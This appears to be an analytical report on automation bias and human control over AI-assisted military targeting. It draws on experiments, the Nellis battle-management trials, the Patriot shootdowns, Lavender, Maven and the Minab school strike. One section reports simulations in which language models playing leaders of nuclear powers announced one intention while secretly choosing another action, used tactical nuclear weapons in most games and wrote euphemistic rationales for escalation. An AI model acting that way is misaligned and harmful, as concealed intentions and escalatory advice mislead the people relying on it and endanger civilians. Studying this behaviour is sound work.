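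*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments with simulated decisions to kill. People identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. This advice reduced their accuracy by about 20 percent. They were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian", and so decide against killing, than to do the reverse.

That asymmetry may not protect civilians in a real headquarters, because people in all these experiments committed to an answer before they learned the machine's. The captain who approved the strike on the pipe truck, in the example from the debate on human control, saw the label "rocket launcher" first and never formed an independent view. An army could copy the experiments by having officers record what they see before the software shows its label. This would take time, but it would also leave a record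 of how often officers and the software disagreed.

A civilian experiment supports this idea. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's leading answers did much better on questions the model had got right, but did not improve meaningfully on those it had got wrong. The comparison covered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, where a human check should be most useful. When people instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, the researchers did not find the same pattern. For the pipe truck, that would mean asking an analyst what is on the truck's bed instead of whether the program is right to call it a launcher.

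### More time and better explanations

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that slowing the process down only partly prevents these mistakes. People using a simulated face recognition system relied on it more when they had less time, but most failed to overrule it when it was wrong at every level of time pressure. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy by 31 percent under low time pressure, 45 percent under medium pressure and 44 percent under high pressure.

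The differences between those figures were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference. It gives a reason to doubt that extra minutes are enough, without suggesting that they are useless.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents in civilian work, said they checked less when the stakes seemed low or the task bored them. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI produced its output. Some skimmed summaries or approved commands without examining them, and some did not notice at the time that their attention had slipped.

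The same study found no single behaviour that reliably marked good or bad oversight. This is a problem for any military that wants to prove human control from its records. A log can show that an officer opened three images and took 40 seconds, but an officer who was not paying attention could leave the same record.

Explanations might help an officer use those 40 seconds. Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that push people to verify an output themselves. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

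Researchers testing whether an explanation works have to separate how well people tell good advice from bad from how inclined they are to agree. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment on automated mission plans, uses two standard measures for this. Sensitivity (*d′*) is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of correct plans that people accept, *F* is the share of wrong plans they accept, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations. Bias (*c*) is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], and a more negative number means a stronger tendency to agree.

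Suppose officers accept 90 percent of a program's correct plans and 50 percent of its wrong ones. Their *d′* is 1.28 and their *c* is −0.64. The designers add a fluent explanation, and the officers now accept 97 percent of the correct plans and 73 percent of the wrong ones. Their *d′* is still about 1.27, but *c* has fallen to −1.25. The officers have become more willing to accept the program's plans without getting better at telling correct plans from wrong ones. A trial that measured only how often they accepted correct plans would make the explanation look like a success.

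### Language models as advisers in a crisis

In most of these experiments, the advice was a single label. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can recommend a whole course of action and generate arguments for it, so researchers have begun to test those recommendations.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

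Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and two of the three cases came from accidents that the simulation introduced at random. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Because only particular scenarios had deadlines, Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. In one game, GPT-5.2 waited until the last turn and chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "controlled but decisive" and "strictly limited to military targets". An officer reading that rationale in a hurry might miss how extreme the option was.

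A very different test gave lower figures. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose nuclear threats or use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and nearly all of those choices were threats. The model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9 percent of its answers.

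The gap between the two studies comes partly from their designs. A model that answers one question has no opponent to escalate against, while Payne's players could provoke each other over many turns. Neither rate predicts what a model would recommend in a real crisis, where it would have different information and instructions.

The most practically useful finding is that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, although only the order of the options changed. A staff officer who asks a model once therefore can't tell a firm recommendation from one that would change on a second try. Asking five times takes little effort, and a split answer would at least warn the officer, though five identical answers could still be wrong. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.

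Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in such tools, wrote this study with CSIS. They released the scenarios and answers, so other researchers can check their results.

Neither study put a person between the model and the decision, so they can show that a model tends to give dangerous advice, but not how often officers would take it. Few studies compare models with people. Payne cites an earlier US–China wargame in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts, but those models date from 2024 or earlier.

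### The battle-management trials at Nellis

Since April 2025, a US Air Force unit from Nellis Air Force Base has tested officers and software together in two-week trials in Las Vegas. The trials are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each trial, companies and a military team write software for one kind of decision, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, try it. The organizers use a model that divides command and control into more than 50 decision points.

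| Trial | Decision | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Which actions against a detected object are possible, permissible and desirable | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, similar error rate |
| Summer 2025 | Which weapon suits which target | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds, some of them unworkable |
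| September 2025 | A full course of action with supporting forces | About 19 minutes, 48 percent workable | Under a minute, 97 percent workable for the best tool |
| May 2026 | All three in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, for one crew |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first trial, in which crews worked through a scenario without help and then faced "similar but not identical" ones with the software. This design controls for differences between crews but not for practice, since every crew had already done the task once before using the software. If half the crews had started with the software, the Air Force could have separated its effect from that of practice. A seven-fold gain is too large to come from practice alone, but a small change in the error rate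 could.

The decision in that trial included what was "permissible", and the software applied constraints such as rules of engagement to each object before a person chose. The crew might never see an option that the software wrongly ruled out, and one that it wrongly allowed would look lawful to them.

Accounts of the second trial differ. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Both accounts can be true if people also proposed unworkable plans.

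The general described the errors as subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. A reviewer would need to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch that error. One algorithm produced valid recommendations 70 percent of the time, and the Department of War says that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. That is encouraging for the developers, but it also means that a result from one version of a program is a poor guide to how the next version will perform.

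In the third trial, which produced the most striking comparison, 97 percent of plans from the best of several software tools were workable, against 48 percent of plans from human crews overall. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports this as a sign of the software's potential, but it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

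Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately put participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, which the computers retained but people forgot. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its program beforehand. In a real war, the data would be classified and messier, and the staff would know their own weapons.

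The Air Force scored the plans itself. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Building courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If a program got each step right 97 percent of the time, and its errors were independent and uncorrected, about 67 percent of its plans would be free of error.

The fourth trial, in May 2026, was the first to chain several steps together. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that a captain said his team had needed up to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six. The team had practised during that week and the developers had improved the software, so the gain has at least two causes. The operators also served as the evaluators, with the programmers sitting behind them, an arrangement that is useful for improving a tool but poorly suited to judging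 it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and he could report only initial trends (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

A later sprint in 2026 used a harder scenario, in which the rules of engagement changed during the run. This is a good test because a program still working from the old rules will keep presenting forbidden options as sound. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes runs with and without the companies' software but gives no figures for speed, accuracy, or how well the tools handled the new rules.

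Published accounts of the Nellis trials give no figures for simulated civilian deaths or friendly losses. A plan counted as "workable" if it was viable and tactically valid, so a workable plan could still kill too many bystanders. The accounts also don't describe a run in which the crew lost communications, so the trials did not test the situation that conditions-based authority is meant for.

Participants also came to trust the tools more as the third trial went on, which Henley presents as a success. That is a success if their trust grew in step with the tools' reliability. The organizers could check this only by recording whether people rejected the bad plans, and the accounts include no figure for that.

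Officers at Nellis use "on the loop" in an unusual sense. For Ohlund, a human in the loop helps build the decision, while a human on the loop lets the computer recommend, sort and rank, then makes the final choice. His colleague Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney told SIGNAL Media for *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a human will always be the final decision-maker. In the usual terms, both arrangements keep a human in the loop. Moving to Ohlund's "on the loop" wouldn't let a machine fire by itself, but people would know less about how a plan was made.

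### Army exercises and smaller staffs

The Army measures its experiments mainly by speed. After the first Project Convergence, a series of field experiments that began in the Arizona desert in 2020, officials said the Army had cut the time from finding a target to firing at it from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That time shows that data can pass quickly between sensors, software and guns, but it doesn't measure how often people would have stopped a wrong shot. They would have had little chance to do so in 20 seconds.

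According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps using the Maven targeting software performed comparably to the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell relied on more than 2,000 support staff. The two groups worked two decades apart and against different targets, so this is not a controlled comparison. If it is roughly right, the same work can be done with far fewer people. But some of those 2,000 people would have examined the same target using different sources, and a few might have raised objections that a smaller staff would miss, a loss that measures of output don't capture.

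### The arithmetic of supervision

A faster process can let more errors through even if the machine is at least as accurate as the people it replaced. In a hypothetical headquarters, three officers split the work of reviewing proposed targets. In the slow process, a human staff sends them 30 proposals an hour. In the fast one, software sends 600. In both, 10 percent of the proposals are wrong. The officers catch 90 percent of the errors when they have six minutes for each proposal and 40 percent when they have 18 seconds. As a simplification, they never reject a correct proposal.

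| | Slow process | Fast process |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per hour | 30 | 600 |
| Time for each | 6 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Wrong proposals per hour | 3 | 60 |
| Share of errors caught | 90 percent | 40 percent |
| Errors approved per hour | 0.3 | 36 |
| Errors among approved targets | About 1 percent | About 6 percent |

The number of errors that get through is the number of proposals, times the error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. Greater speed increases the number of proposals and, because reviewers have less time, the share of errors they miss. Here the headquarters handles 20 times as many proposals and approves 120 times as many wrong ones.

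Hiring more reviewers would restore the old error rate but not the old number of errors. With 60 officers, each proposal would again get six minutes of review, and the share of errors among approved targets would return to about 1 percent. Officers would still wrongly approve six targets an hour because they would approve so many more targets overall. With three officers, the software's error rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 1.8 percent to restore the old share of wrong approvals, and to about 0.08 percent to restore the old number.

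More accurate software may also make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose the software's error rate in the example falls from 10 to 5 percent, and the officers, who now see fewer mistakes, catch only 10 percent of those mistakes instead of 40. The headquarters then approves 27 wrong targets an hour instead of 36, a drop of only a quarter even though the software makes half as many errors.

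Supporters of the Nellis tools could argue that commanders want more options rather than more attacks. If software proposes 600 strikes and officers study only the best 30, each of those still gets six minutes, and in such a headquarters speed could improve decisions. That depends on whether officers or software pick the 30. In the summer 2025 trial, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer reviewing one company's solutions at that rate would have had at most 0.6 seconds for each, so software would have to draw up the shortlist. If the software doesn't account for weather either when it writes plans or when it ranks them, every plan on the list may have the same flaw.

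The catch rates in this example are invented because the Air Force's accounts of the trials don't include real ones. The organizers of an exercise could measure real rates by planting proposals they know to be wrong. If officers caught 8 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate would be 40 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. With 200 planted errors and 80 catches, the range would narrow to roughly 33 to 47 percent. At 600 proposals an hour, the organizers could plant 200 errors in an afternoon.

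## What operations show about human decisions under pressure

Real wars contain errors that no experimenter introduced, and a good inquiry can establish what people saw, how long they had to decide and why they went ahead. Governments publish few such inquiries. For recent operations that used AI, most of the detail comes from journalists, whose sources are often anonymous, and the armed forces involved dispute some of it.

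### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait as it returned to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry that established the main facts.

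As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Programmers had based the computer's criteria on many such missiles from around the world, which made the criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer because its IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about.

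The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed the Tornado jet as a missile coming straight at them, and their instructors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, so a delay would have helped even if the crew had used the extra time badly.

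The battery's communications equipment was also still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew couldn't see the wider air picture and had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous" operation among the contributory causes, by which it means people working without their headquarters.

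Self-defence worked here much like a conditions-based authority. The rules allowed the crew to fire on their own authority if a missile attacked them, and the computer indicated that one was. The crew made the final decision, but software had determined whether the condition applied. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

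In April 2003 Patriot missiles also killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. If all three groups relied on Patriot's classification, their agreement was much weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

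The Army had reason to expect such errors. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that prewar tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. Hawley finds the conditions for automation bias in both cases but cautions against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had taught them. On this account, the most important human decisions came years before the war, when officials chose how to automate the system and what to tell its users.

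### Why air defences fire so quickly

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic". The board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design. A crew that had to identify every target carefully would let some through, as would a crew using the gun that protects a base from drones.

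Patriot units also carried out their main task, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per flight. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, two of them against friendly aircraft, which is an error rate of 18 percent. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The rates differ because real targets were so rare that even a tiny rate of false alarms produced a large share of the shots, as in the example of the 200 ships in the strait.

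The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war. The IFF fix may help more when a crew has only seconds to decide, since a working IFF reply would have stopped the attack on the Tornado without any extra thought by the crew.

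The board expected future wars to combine missile attacks with heavy friendly air traffic, so a commander could not rely on switching between an automatic mode for the first and a slower mode for the second. Operators would have to take more time over some tracks while the system dealt with others in seconds, and they would still depend on software to tell the two kinds apart.

### Mistakes people made without autonomy

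People also fire on their own side without help from a machine. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in August 2009 while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. The platoon had been fighting in the mountains for about twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet. The details come from his own account, which is credible partly because he blames himself.

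Ramos had three sources that agreed, but they may not have been independent, because soldiers who expect the enemy from one direction are more likely to see one there. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision, because ground combat requires judgments about intent and context that he believes AI can't make.

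He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where he thinks targets are easier to tell apart. The Patriot cases count against this view, because an uncluttered sky helps only if the system can recognize friendly aircraft. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return, and the computer still classified it as a missile.

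In the worst of the older cases, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The official US inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The crew would have done better to trust the system's data.

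In the 2003 war, a US pilot also fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some systemic, so neither "human error" nor "machine error" describes it well.

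### Target lists in Gaza

Air-defence crews react to something that seems to be attacking them. Software that generates targets creates a different pressure, because it can list more people and buildings than humans can examine. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore notes that Israel used AI to increase the number of targets in Gaza before the United States used AI on a large scale in Iran.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a program called Lavender in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. A person approved each target, but one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army had adopted the program's lists after checking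 a sample and finding about 90 percent of the names correct.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking the target's sex would have caught very few of these errors, because a male police officer or a man who shared a militant's name would have passed the check. More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to look at different evidence.

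The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and military directives. However, the military had publicly described another system, the Gospel, as a way to produce targets quickly with automatic tools.

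The military's denial partly concerned what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. The rules could require an independent examination even if officers spent only 20 seconds on it. Logs of how long each review took and what the officer opened would help settle the dispute, but none are public.

If the officers were right, both Lavender and human decisions contributed to civilian deaths. They said that commanders allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, while the military maintains that it assesses proportionality for each target. If commanders did set that limit, many civilians would have died even with a perfectly accurate target list.

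### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, autonomy has spread mainly because of jamming. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video, but often loses the picture close to the target, where jammers are strongest and the drone is flying low. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks the vehicle in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost.

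The pilot decides to attack before the last stretch of the flight. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the final 500 metres in 18 seconds. During that time, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack if the vehicle's crew surrenders, or if the software loses the marked vehicle behind smoke and picks up another one. Under the US directive, such a drone would normally be semi-autonomous. The pilot's information is much more recent than that of a commander who sends a munition to search for two hours.

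Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That potential gain explains why armies want the software. But the estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and it does not measure how often the drones hit the wrong vehicle.

There is less evidence of drones that select targets themselves. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone can search for and choose targets using AI. Ukraine has examined captured drones, so the claim deserves some weight, but it comes from one side in the war. Examining a drone can show what it was built to do, but may not show how often it attacked a target that no person had selected.

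### Maven in the war with Iran

The largest known US use of AI for targeting has been in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month.

Officials have publicly described Maven's general role. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combined data from radar signals, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into a single picture. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack, including the direction and the munitions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders to make "smarter decisions faster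 than the enemy can react".

The number of strikes doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but analysts had built large target lists before the war, several officers could have worked in parallel, and approvals could have come days earlier. Without records of the reviews, nobody can judge the quality of the decisions from the pace of the bombing.

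Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have extremely little time to check whether targets are legitimate. He also thinks that leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Unnamed sources cited by Axios said that Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in November. People had to decide whether more strikes would help to end the war, a decision Maven was not designed to make, and they may have found it harder to stop when new targets were always available.

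### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave higher figures. The mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles.

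Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected its report, and the Pentagon has not published its own investigation.

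Public information was enough to identify the building as a school. It had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to the law and security journal Just Security. It had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that Google Earth images showed a play area as early as 2017. The school also had a website.

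Just Security writes that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base, and that Central Command officers reportedly produced the coordinates without checking the label against current images. The error seems to have begun when people failed to update a database, years before Maven could have used it in this war.

What happened next is less certain. EconoTimes summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that cites unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's review. They said that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts and decisions that had changed their role.

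Three unnamed sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence were ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If these sources are right, the software flagged the intelligence as old and people proceeded without re-verifying it. Such warnings do little good if staff can proceed without looking at a new image.

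In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed analysts who missed changes in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make that error. This conflicts less with Bloomberg's account than the headline suggests, because analysts could have left the wrong label in the database and Maven could then have turned it into a recommendation that looked more reliable than it was.

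None of these accounts reports that software misclassified an image of the school as a barracks or that Maven ordered the attack. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Anthropic's Claude helped Maven identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The public evidence supports a suspicion that fast software passed on an old human error and that people checked it less because of its source, but this is not enough to call the strike an AI error.

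David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Neither the officer's identity nor the time available for the decision is public. If he is right, the strike had a human in the loop and needed no senior review under the US directive. The failure was in the check on whether the record was still accurate.

A slower process might have produced the same result. Staff working by hand from the same database would have found the same label, which they had not corrected during years without time pressure. But a person who spent an hour preparing each target would have had more chances to open a recent image. Investigators could look for evidence by checking whether staff had approved the site before Maven recommended it.

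The investigators' findings reached Central Command in April. An official told KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, that failures going back years had caused the delay since then. On 19 May Cooper said that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials planned to hold back the findings until after the November elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

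The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, but this news site's account needs better confirmation. Such a tool could have caught the error at Minab if it compared the old record with recent images and public websites, but not if it only checked one military database against another that had copied the same label.

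### What the operational record leaves out

The time people had to decide is central to the argument about human control, but an official inquiry established it in only one of these cases.

| Case | Human decision | Time available | Evidence for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Fire at the supposed missile | About one minute | Official inquiry |
| Gaza | Approve a name from Lavender | About 20 seconds | One unnamed officer, in an account the military disputes |
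| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Mark the target before the software takes over | Varies with the flight | No systematic public record |
| Minab | Approve the strike | Unknown | The Pentagon's findings are unpublished |

The facts of the Tornado case are clear partly because both victims were allied airmen. The RAF inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from US personnel. Families in Gaza or Minab have no comparable way to obtain the records of the force that attacked them. Even for Patriot, the public can read only a summary of the Defense Science Board's report because the full version is classified.

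Public cases are also a skewed sample. If an officer notices a school and rejects the target, there is no destroyed building for journalists to ask about, so successful human checks go largely unseen. Many mistakes may also go unseen, particularly when there are few victims and the place is hard to reach. Armed forces publish the numbers that suit them, such as targets struck. These distortions differ in direction, and nobody outside the armed forces can tell which is largest.

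Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot and later advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

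The hardest gap to fill is the lack of evidence on how the first day of the Iran war would have gone without Maven. Comparing it with the invasion of Iraq would mix the effect of the software with differences in the enemy, the weapons, the rules of engagement and the number of staff who protect civilians. A rise or fall in civilian deaths per strike would therefore not prove that AI had caused the change.

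The Pentagon could still audit its existing records by drawing 100 of the first day's 1,000 targets at random and asking analysts who had not worked on them to compare each file with images and public information from before the strike. If three files were dangerously out of date, the best estimate for the whole day would be 30 such files, with a plausible range from about 6 to 85. The audit would show whether Minab was a rare failure or one of dozens, but it could not isolate Maven's effect.
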